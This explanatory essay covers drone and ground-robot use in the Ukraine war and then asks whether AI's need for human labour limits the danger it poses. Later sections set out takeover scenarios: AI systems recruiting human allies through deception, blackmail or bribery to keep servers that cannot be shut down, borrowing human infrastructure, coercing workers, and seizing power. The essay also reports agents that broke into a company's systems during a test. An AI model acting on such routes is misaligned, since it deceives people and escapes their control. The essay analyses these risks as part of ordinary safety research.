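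Ukraine and Russia both make drones in very large numbers. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says his country plans to produce eight or nine million FPV drones in 2026. In Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, says Russian makers can produce more than 15,000 a day, about as many as they made in a month in 2023. That would be about 5.5 million a year. Ukraine's Defence Ministry thinks Russia is aiming for more than seven million. Either government could be exaggerating.

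Casualties haven't risen in proportion to drone strikes. Ukrainian drones hit 105,800 targets in January and 200,218 in June, according to ministry figures reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). But Russian casualties from drones peaked in March at almost 34,000 and were slightly lower in September. Many of the additional targets were probably vehicles, other drones and equipment.

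Soldiers have also adapted. Firsov says Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have a few. Verkkouutiset's *Rintaman huoltoa suojataan massiivisilla verkkojen tunneleilla* (2026) reports that Ukraine has covered more than 40 km of roads near Kherson with tunnels of netting, because even a light net can stop a drone.

### What the drones do by themselves

In the most common form of autonomy, software steers the drone at the end of its flight. A person finds and marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, so the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link. Some drones also navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored maps, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край*, which relays a Business Insider interview.

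A few drones may also find their own targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that experts told the BBC Ukraine's Hornet can identify and track targets after flying to an area a person has chosen. The interview relayed by Dnes.bg says the same drone is linked to an operator by satellite, with software that holds the target if the link fails. Both accounts may be right about different missions, but they differ on whether a person approves each target, which is the most important point.

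Ukraine's Defence Ministry says the number of AI-guided drone strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, a drone had to fly two kilometres and detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The tenfold rise doesn't show how many people were killed without anyone approving the target, because "AI-guided" includes drones that only stay locked on a target that a pilot chose.

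Rob Lee, a military analyst, says Russia uses drones with AI against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, but that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). These errors won't necessarily slow adoption, because an army that cares little about whom it hits can use inaccurate software anyway. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

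### Crews, factories and radio links

Drones still need a lot of people. In April 2026 Russia had 101,000 soldiers in its drone forces and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief in Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). At 15,000 new drones a day, 101,000 soldiers would get about one each per week. This ratio gives only a rough idea of how much labour goes into finding targets, preparing drones and getting them close enough to launch, because many of these soldiers don't fly drones and other units do.

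The factories depend on imported parts, and neither Russia nor Ukraine could keep replacing its drones for long without them. Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in one new Russian drone, the Geran-5 K5-K, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

A lost radio link can stop a drone immediately. In November 2026, new restrictions on SpaceX's Starshield satellite service affected Ukrainian crews trying to shoot down Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, citing Axios). Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and others by finishing the flight autonomously. Autonomy therefore removes one way to stop a drone, though nets work just as well against autonomous drones as against remotely piloted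 ones.

### Ground robots

Armies also use thousands of robots on wheels or tracks, mostly to carry supplies. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026)). The robots bring food and ammunition to the front and carry wounded soldiers back through areas where drones would destroy an ordinary lorry. Some lay mines or carry weapons. In April, Zelenskyy said that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry, and that the soldiers there had surrendered.

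These robots don't last long. Ukraine's ministry had contracted more than 22,000 of them by July, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Dividing the 66,300 missions by that number gives about three for each robot ordered, though the factories had probably not delivered all of them. The robots also create a constant need for trained operators, according to the same report.

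Russian losses of ground robots are hard to establish. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The larger number may include robots that were damaged and later repaired. Such a large gap between two official Ukrainian counts is a reason for some caution about the war's other statistics too.

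So far, ground robots have probably saved more soldiers on their own side than they have killed on the enemy's. They could become much more dangerous if armies mount weapons on more of them, but they would still be slower and easier to hit than flying drones.

### If an AI system acted on its own

Most harm from autonomous machines would come from accidents or misuse. A drone that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle has malfunctioned. A drone that correctly finds a tank in an area chosen by a commander is being used as ordered, even if nobody approved that specific target. Safety researchers worry about a different kind of autonomy, in which an AI system uses machines for a purpose that no person gave it.

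Such a system would have no more machines available than a human attacker with the same access. Its main advantage would be coordination. It might be able to direct a thousand cars at once, which few people could do, and so use a larger share of the machines. Better software wouldn't recharge, refuel or rearm them, though. A small drone's battery lasts well under an hour and a walking humanoid's lasts a few hours, and a person has to fit each new warhead to a drone. If people noticed and stopped helping, most of the machines would be useless within a day.

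If an AI system chose targets for an army, crews might not immediately notice that its orders were unsound, and could go on loading and launching drones. The system would then have the army's whole supply without breaking into anything. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, partly because a drone flying 200 km by itself could malfunction and threaten civilians or its own side. An operator also helps guard against software deliberately misusing the drone, provided the operator can see the target and has time to refuse.

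AI could do harm through computer networks or by influencing people as well, and the limits on machines don't apply there.

### What limits each machine now

| Kind of machine | Main limit on harm | Is it loosening? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | few robots, often kept away from people | yes, as sales grow and makers try to bring robots closer to workers |
| Industrial robots | bolted down, with few people in reach | slowly, as more arms share a workspace with people |
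| Driverless cars | small fleets | yes, as companies add cars and cities |
| Connected ordinary cars | drivers, and the difficulty of reaching the controls | unclear, because both electronic controls and security rules are spreading |
| Armed drones | crews, radio links and defences | yes for crews and links, but defences are improving |
| Ground robots | operators and heavy losses | yes for use, with missions up fourfold in 2026 |

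Labour is the main limit on drones. Factories can already make millions of them, and software that keeps a drone on its target reduces the skill a pilot needs. Russia has cut operator training from three months to two. Ukraine hopes that autonomy will let one person manage several drones at once. If a crew could manage ten drones in the time it now takes to fly one, the same number of soldiers could launch ten times as many, until supplies of drones or explosives ran short.

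### Local harm or harm at scale?

There is a good argument that physical limits will keep harm from machines local for the next few years. A robot can hurt only the people it can reach. It needs power, and people can usually switch it off or walk away from it. Each additional robot has to come from a factory, whereas a computer virus can copy itself around the world in minutes. The injury records and the small numbers of humanoids and driverless cars fit this view.

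Cheap drones cause most of the casualties in the largest war in Europe since 1945, despite their short battery life, tiny payloads and fragile communication links. They can also reach distant targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to places near Russian airbases and says it hit 41 aircraft. When some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along the planned route, according to Dnes.bg. By November 2026 Ukrainian long-range drones had hit a target almost 3,000 km away, Kryzhanivska reports.

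The objection refutes the general claim that machines can't do mass harm while their hardware is poor. A drone doesn't need dexterity or durability, and it can fail 24 times out of 25 if replacements are cheap enough. So the problems that hold back useful robots, such as weak hands and worn-out joints, are a bad guide to how dangerous weapons are.

But two governments pay for the drones, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers and factory workers build, supply and launch them, so their use doesn't show that machines could cause such harm without people. Even with this support, drones make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely, according to the Latvian report. So in the near term, the largest physical danger comes from armies and other organised groups using many cheap machines. A robot fleet acting alone would be much easier to stop, though it would become harder to stop as each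 machine needed fewer people to keep it working.

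## Does AI's need for human labour limit the danger?

Like drones and robotaxis, the computers that run AI depend on people, most of whom work in power stations, factories and mines. If they all stopped work, AI would stop too. This dependence could protect people, because an AI system with long-term goals would have a reason to keep them alive, and they could stop it by refusing to work. Both protections would end once AI could do the work itself.

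Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls this point self-sufficiency. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

Such a population would have to grow as well as survive. It could first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would eventually run out. After that it would need more mines, chip factories and power stations.

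Ability alone isn't enough to meet the definition. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people still did that work and there were few robots, the AI would lose its electricity when the people died. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

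### What people do to keep AI running

The last column of the table is a rough guess at how long a large data centre could keep running if everyone in that job stopped work.

| Job | What people do | Time until AI suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | run power stations, repair lines | hours to weeks |
| Cooling | maintain pumps and chillers, treat water | days to months |
| Data-centre repair | replace failed chips, cables and power supplies | months |
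| Networks | splice fibre-optic cables, climb poles to replace them | months |
| Transport | drive lorries, load ships | days to weeks for fuel, years for chips |
| Mining and refining | dig up fuel, metals and quartz, purify silicon | weeks for fuel, years for chip materials |
| Chip making | run and repair the machines that etch chips | years |

Power and cooling are the most urgent jobs for AI to take over from people, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat and its chips have to shut down within minutes if the cooling fails. Chip making can stop for the longest time, but it is probably the hardest job to take over.

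### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has described a conflict with a powerful AI in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies in an essay that the AI would probably doom itself too. Without people, power stations would break down and nobody would make the spare parts. The AI would also need new chips, since the graphics processors it runs on last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can do each step of making them, and their engineers learn much of what they know from one another through experience.

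If chips fail at random and last six years on average, the share still working after t years is

e^(−t/6)

or 43% after five years and 19% after ten.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to make chips by itself, but argues that an AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its own future. Good robot hands wouldn't remove that risk, because most people have excellent hands and still couldn't make a chip without a lot of training. If the AI tested its skills first, people would have a chance to notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is running its own electricity grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

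The essay also discusses an AI that forces or persuades skilled workers to help until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this is possible but difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world, not just a small group chosen for being easy to persuade.

The argument depends on the assumption that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. But people sometimes kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might do the same.

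The argument about visible tests is weaker than it seems, because most of the steps towards self-sufficiency would look like ordinary business. People could watch each of them and see no reason to object. A chip factory that ran without workers, for example, would be very profitable, and its owners would probably announce it proudly.

A reader commenting on the essay agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but complains that the essay doesn't try to solve the problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce them.

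An AI could ration its chips. If it ran a tenth of them and kept the rest as spares, six years' supply could in principle last sixty, provided the spares didn't deteriorate and it had robots to fit them. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, although the electronics connected to them fail sooner. With enough working robots, a small AI population might therefore survive on leftover equipment for decades while it learned to make replacements. "Suicide" is therefore too strong a word, but AI Impacts' main point holds, because relying on leftover equipment would still be a terrible risk for an AI that could simply wait.

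### Borrowing human infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a similar objection in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It would start with computers and industrial machines people had already built. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed human help.

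Yudkowsky and Soares's account is compatible with most of what AI Impacts says. AI Impacts argues that an AI shouldn't kill everyone before it is self-sufficient, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that waits until it is. On both accounts, people are safe from deliberate extinction while the AI needs them. The main disagreement is over whether people would use that time to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the time to be short, partly because software is easy to copy. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. But copying software adds only thinking capacity, not physical labour. A million copies could perhaps design a mine in an afternoon, but they would then have to wait for somebody to dig it.

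Biology might offer a way round the shortage of robots. In their debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee discuss whether a very intelligent AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living things grow from common materials and repair themselves, so such machines would need a much simpler supply chain than steel robots. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that people build excellent aeroplanes but still have no idea how to build a bird. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence either way, and Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability.

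### People acting as an AI's hands

Digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands", according to Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety organisation. An AI could therefore try to find people to carry out physical tasks for it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems might get human help. He sets aside the question of motive and supposes that a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person, cooperate against humanity. He acknowledges that people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers, so the AI systems would need servers that nobody would shut down. To get them, they could recruit human allies with money, deception, blackmail or a promise of better treatment after a takeover. The allies would rent land and servers in their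 own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary human property.

There is already some evidence that AI can influence what people do. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had not campaigned for this. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But going to a parade involves little effort or risk, and neither case shows that people would knowingly risk prison for an AI, or keep working for one that had attacked their country.

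Most of the people an AI needed wouldn't have to know they were helping it. An electrician who repairs a substation works for a power company, and the repair keeps the lights on in a hospital as well as a data centre. As long as they were paid and the shops were open, most people would probably go to work as usual, whoever controlled the data centre. So AI Impacts overstates what an AI would need when it suggests that it would have to win over everyone with a relevant skill.

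Refusing to work is also a clumsy way to stop an AI, because a general strike by power workers would cut off hospitals too. Disconnecting the data centres would be better, and people can do that today if they know which ones to disconnect and can manage without whatever else those computers do. Managing without them will become harder as companies and governments hand more of their work to AI.

### Ten years or fifty?

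Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, and might do so within five. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases these estimates mainly on the slow spread of driverless cars and pavement robots.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about software than you might expect from these numbers. Cotra recalls Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee doubts it would have enough good robot bodies, while Cotra thinks weak software is the bigger obstacle.

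*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* gives some support to Cotra's view. It assumes that AI can already do almost all remote work, and uses American economic data to estimate what jobs would remain in an economy that only builds more robots, chips and factories, with no waiters, teachers or babysitters. More than half of the tasks in this economy's essential occupations are unnecessary or can be done remotely. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, and 8% involve reading instruments or inspecting things, which sensors could mostly handle. The other 33% need movement and dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is installation, maintenance and repair, the hardest kind to automate.

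By the article's estimate, machines would fail at a few percent of the tasks if somebody tried to automate everything today, even with such an AI in control. These tasks include connecting parts by feel where nobody can see them, and routing loose cables. A few percent hardly matters for economic growth, because people can do the remaining work, but a self-sufficient AI would by definition have no people to do it. It would have to redesign the equipment so that no task required reaching behind a panel, or scrap a machine whenever a part back there failed. The estimate is therefore better evidence that robots could transform industry than that AI could soon manage without people.

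### Robots that repair robots

Lee's strongest reason for expecting a long wait is repair. If robots have to repair one another, the repairers will need repairs too. Suppose each hour of robot work creates h hours of repair work, counting the repairs to the robots that do the repairing. The share of all robot time left for other work is

1 − h

Let h be the hours of robot labour needed to maintain a robot for each hour it works. If h is 0.1, robots can spend 90% of their time in mines and factories, but if h is 1 or more, repairs leave no time for other work. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot needs 20 hours of a human mechanic's time after every 100 hours of work. Robot mechanics working at a fifth of human speed would need 100 hours for the same repairs, so the fleet would spend all its time on maintenance. A robot can therefore be a good purchase for a factory with human mechanics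 and still be useless to a self-sufficient AI.

The number of bodies therefore matters. Lee says an AI that needed only a thousand could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, but he thinks a modern economy needs far more.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI trying to run the factories without those people would lack the same knowledge.

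Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating these jobs will be profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on who has a reason to collect the knowledge. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, which would give companies a strong reason to automate chip making. Lee suspects that TSMC has already automated most of the routine work and that the remaining work is mainly repairs by people with rare expertise. Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that the incentive to automate may be much weaker for the thousands of less valuable parts further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of making those parts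 without special training for each job.

Cotra's second answer is plausible for work that gives quick results, but chip making often doesn't. A batch of advanced chips typically spends around three months in the factory, so ten successive full attempts would take two and a half years. An AI could shorten this by testing single steps and running many experiments at once, but it couldn't speed up the factory just by thinking faster.

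### How many people does AI need?

Nobody has counted the people whose work AI depends on. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like somebody to count the people at each step from mine to data centre, and to repeat the count over time.

Suppose the number of people needed is now 20 million. It would have to fall by 63% a year to reach 1,000 in ten years, or by 18% a year to reach 1,000 in 50 years. A few annual counts could therefore show which forecast was closer, as long as they measured the people needed for a fixed amount of AI. The total could rise even while automation advanced, because the industry was growing.

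AI could still need many workers if the work is spread over many places. If robots did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would be full-time work for only 200,000 of the 20 million people. But Lee points out that if an AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. If the work were spread over 500,000 sites and each needed one person on hand day and night, covering them would take 2.1 million people working 40 hours a week, even if most of them were usually idle.

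Cotra suggests that millions of robots with only thousands of human helpers might be enough. Lee disagrees. He expects companies to pair specialised machines with a few people, which would increase production without bringing AI much closer to independence. He would therefore track progress towards independence by the number of humanoids, while Cotra would count any machine that replaced people in the production chain.

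No robot has yet been shown to keep other robots working for long without people, which supports Lee's doubts about ten years. His median of 50 years has less support, because it relies on the slow spread of earlier machines, and AI researchers far more capable than today's might speed up the development of later machines.

### Extinction

AI's need for human labour gives the most protection against extinction. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. He concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible. The AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human support. It would need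 this last ability because survivors would be scattered around the world, and it would have to continue its attack after society had begun to collapse.

This argument is stronger than AI Impacts' in one way, because it doesn't depend on the AI wanting to survive. An AI indifferent to its own future would still lose its electricity before it had killed everyone. But an attempt that failed could kill billions of people, and the protection would disappear once AI became self-sufficient.

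### Seizure of power

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that those who take power by force rarely kill the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in this way could then take as long as it liked to pursue any other goal, including human extinction.

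The percentage is misleading because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion and the German army that was already in the country. The Dutch surrendered because they believed the threat of more bombing. An AI would need some equivalent, such as control of an army's weapons or the loyalty of people who had them. Still, the main point is right, because every dictator has ruled while depending on farmers, engineers and soldiers. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while needing people for important physical work.

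An AI in that position might direct people closely. Lee imagines a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He hopes nobody would put up with it, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. The arrangement could also develop peacefully. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of very rapid industrial growth, before robots replace the workers.

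Workers who knew what was happening could still resist. Ten million people in dozens of countries would be hard to coerce, especially if they could damage the machines they look after. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. The rest of humanity could then do little by withholding its labour, even though AI was not yet self-sufficient.

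### Large but recoverable damage

An AI's need for human labour does little to prevent damage that is done before people can withdraw their help. An attack on a computer network needs no robots and may take only hours, while a data centre can run for months without a new cable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR reported the next month that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

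An AI that planned for the long term would have some reason to avoid damaging the power grid or the chip industry, because it would harm itself by doing so. It would not have the same reason to spare a bank or a hospital's records. Nor does this reason restrain an AI that is following a narrow instruction or has misunderstood one. Human labour matters more after the damage is done, when engineers disconnect the affected computers, restore the data and repair what is broken.
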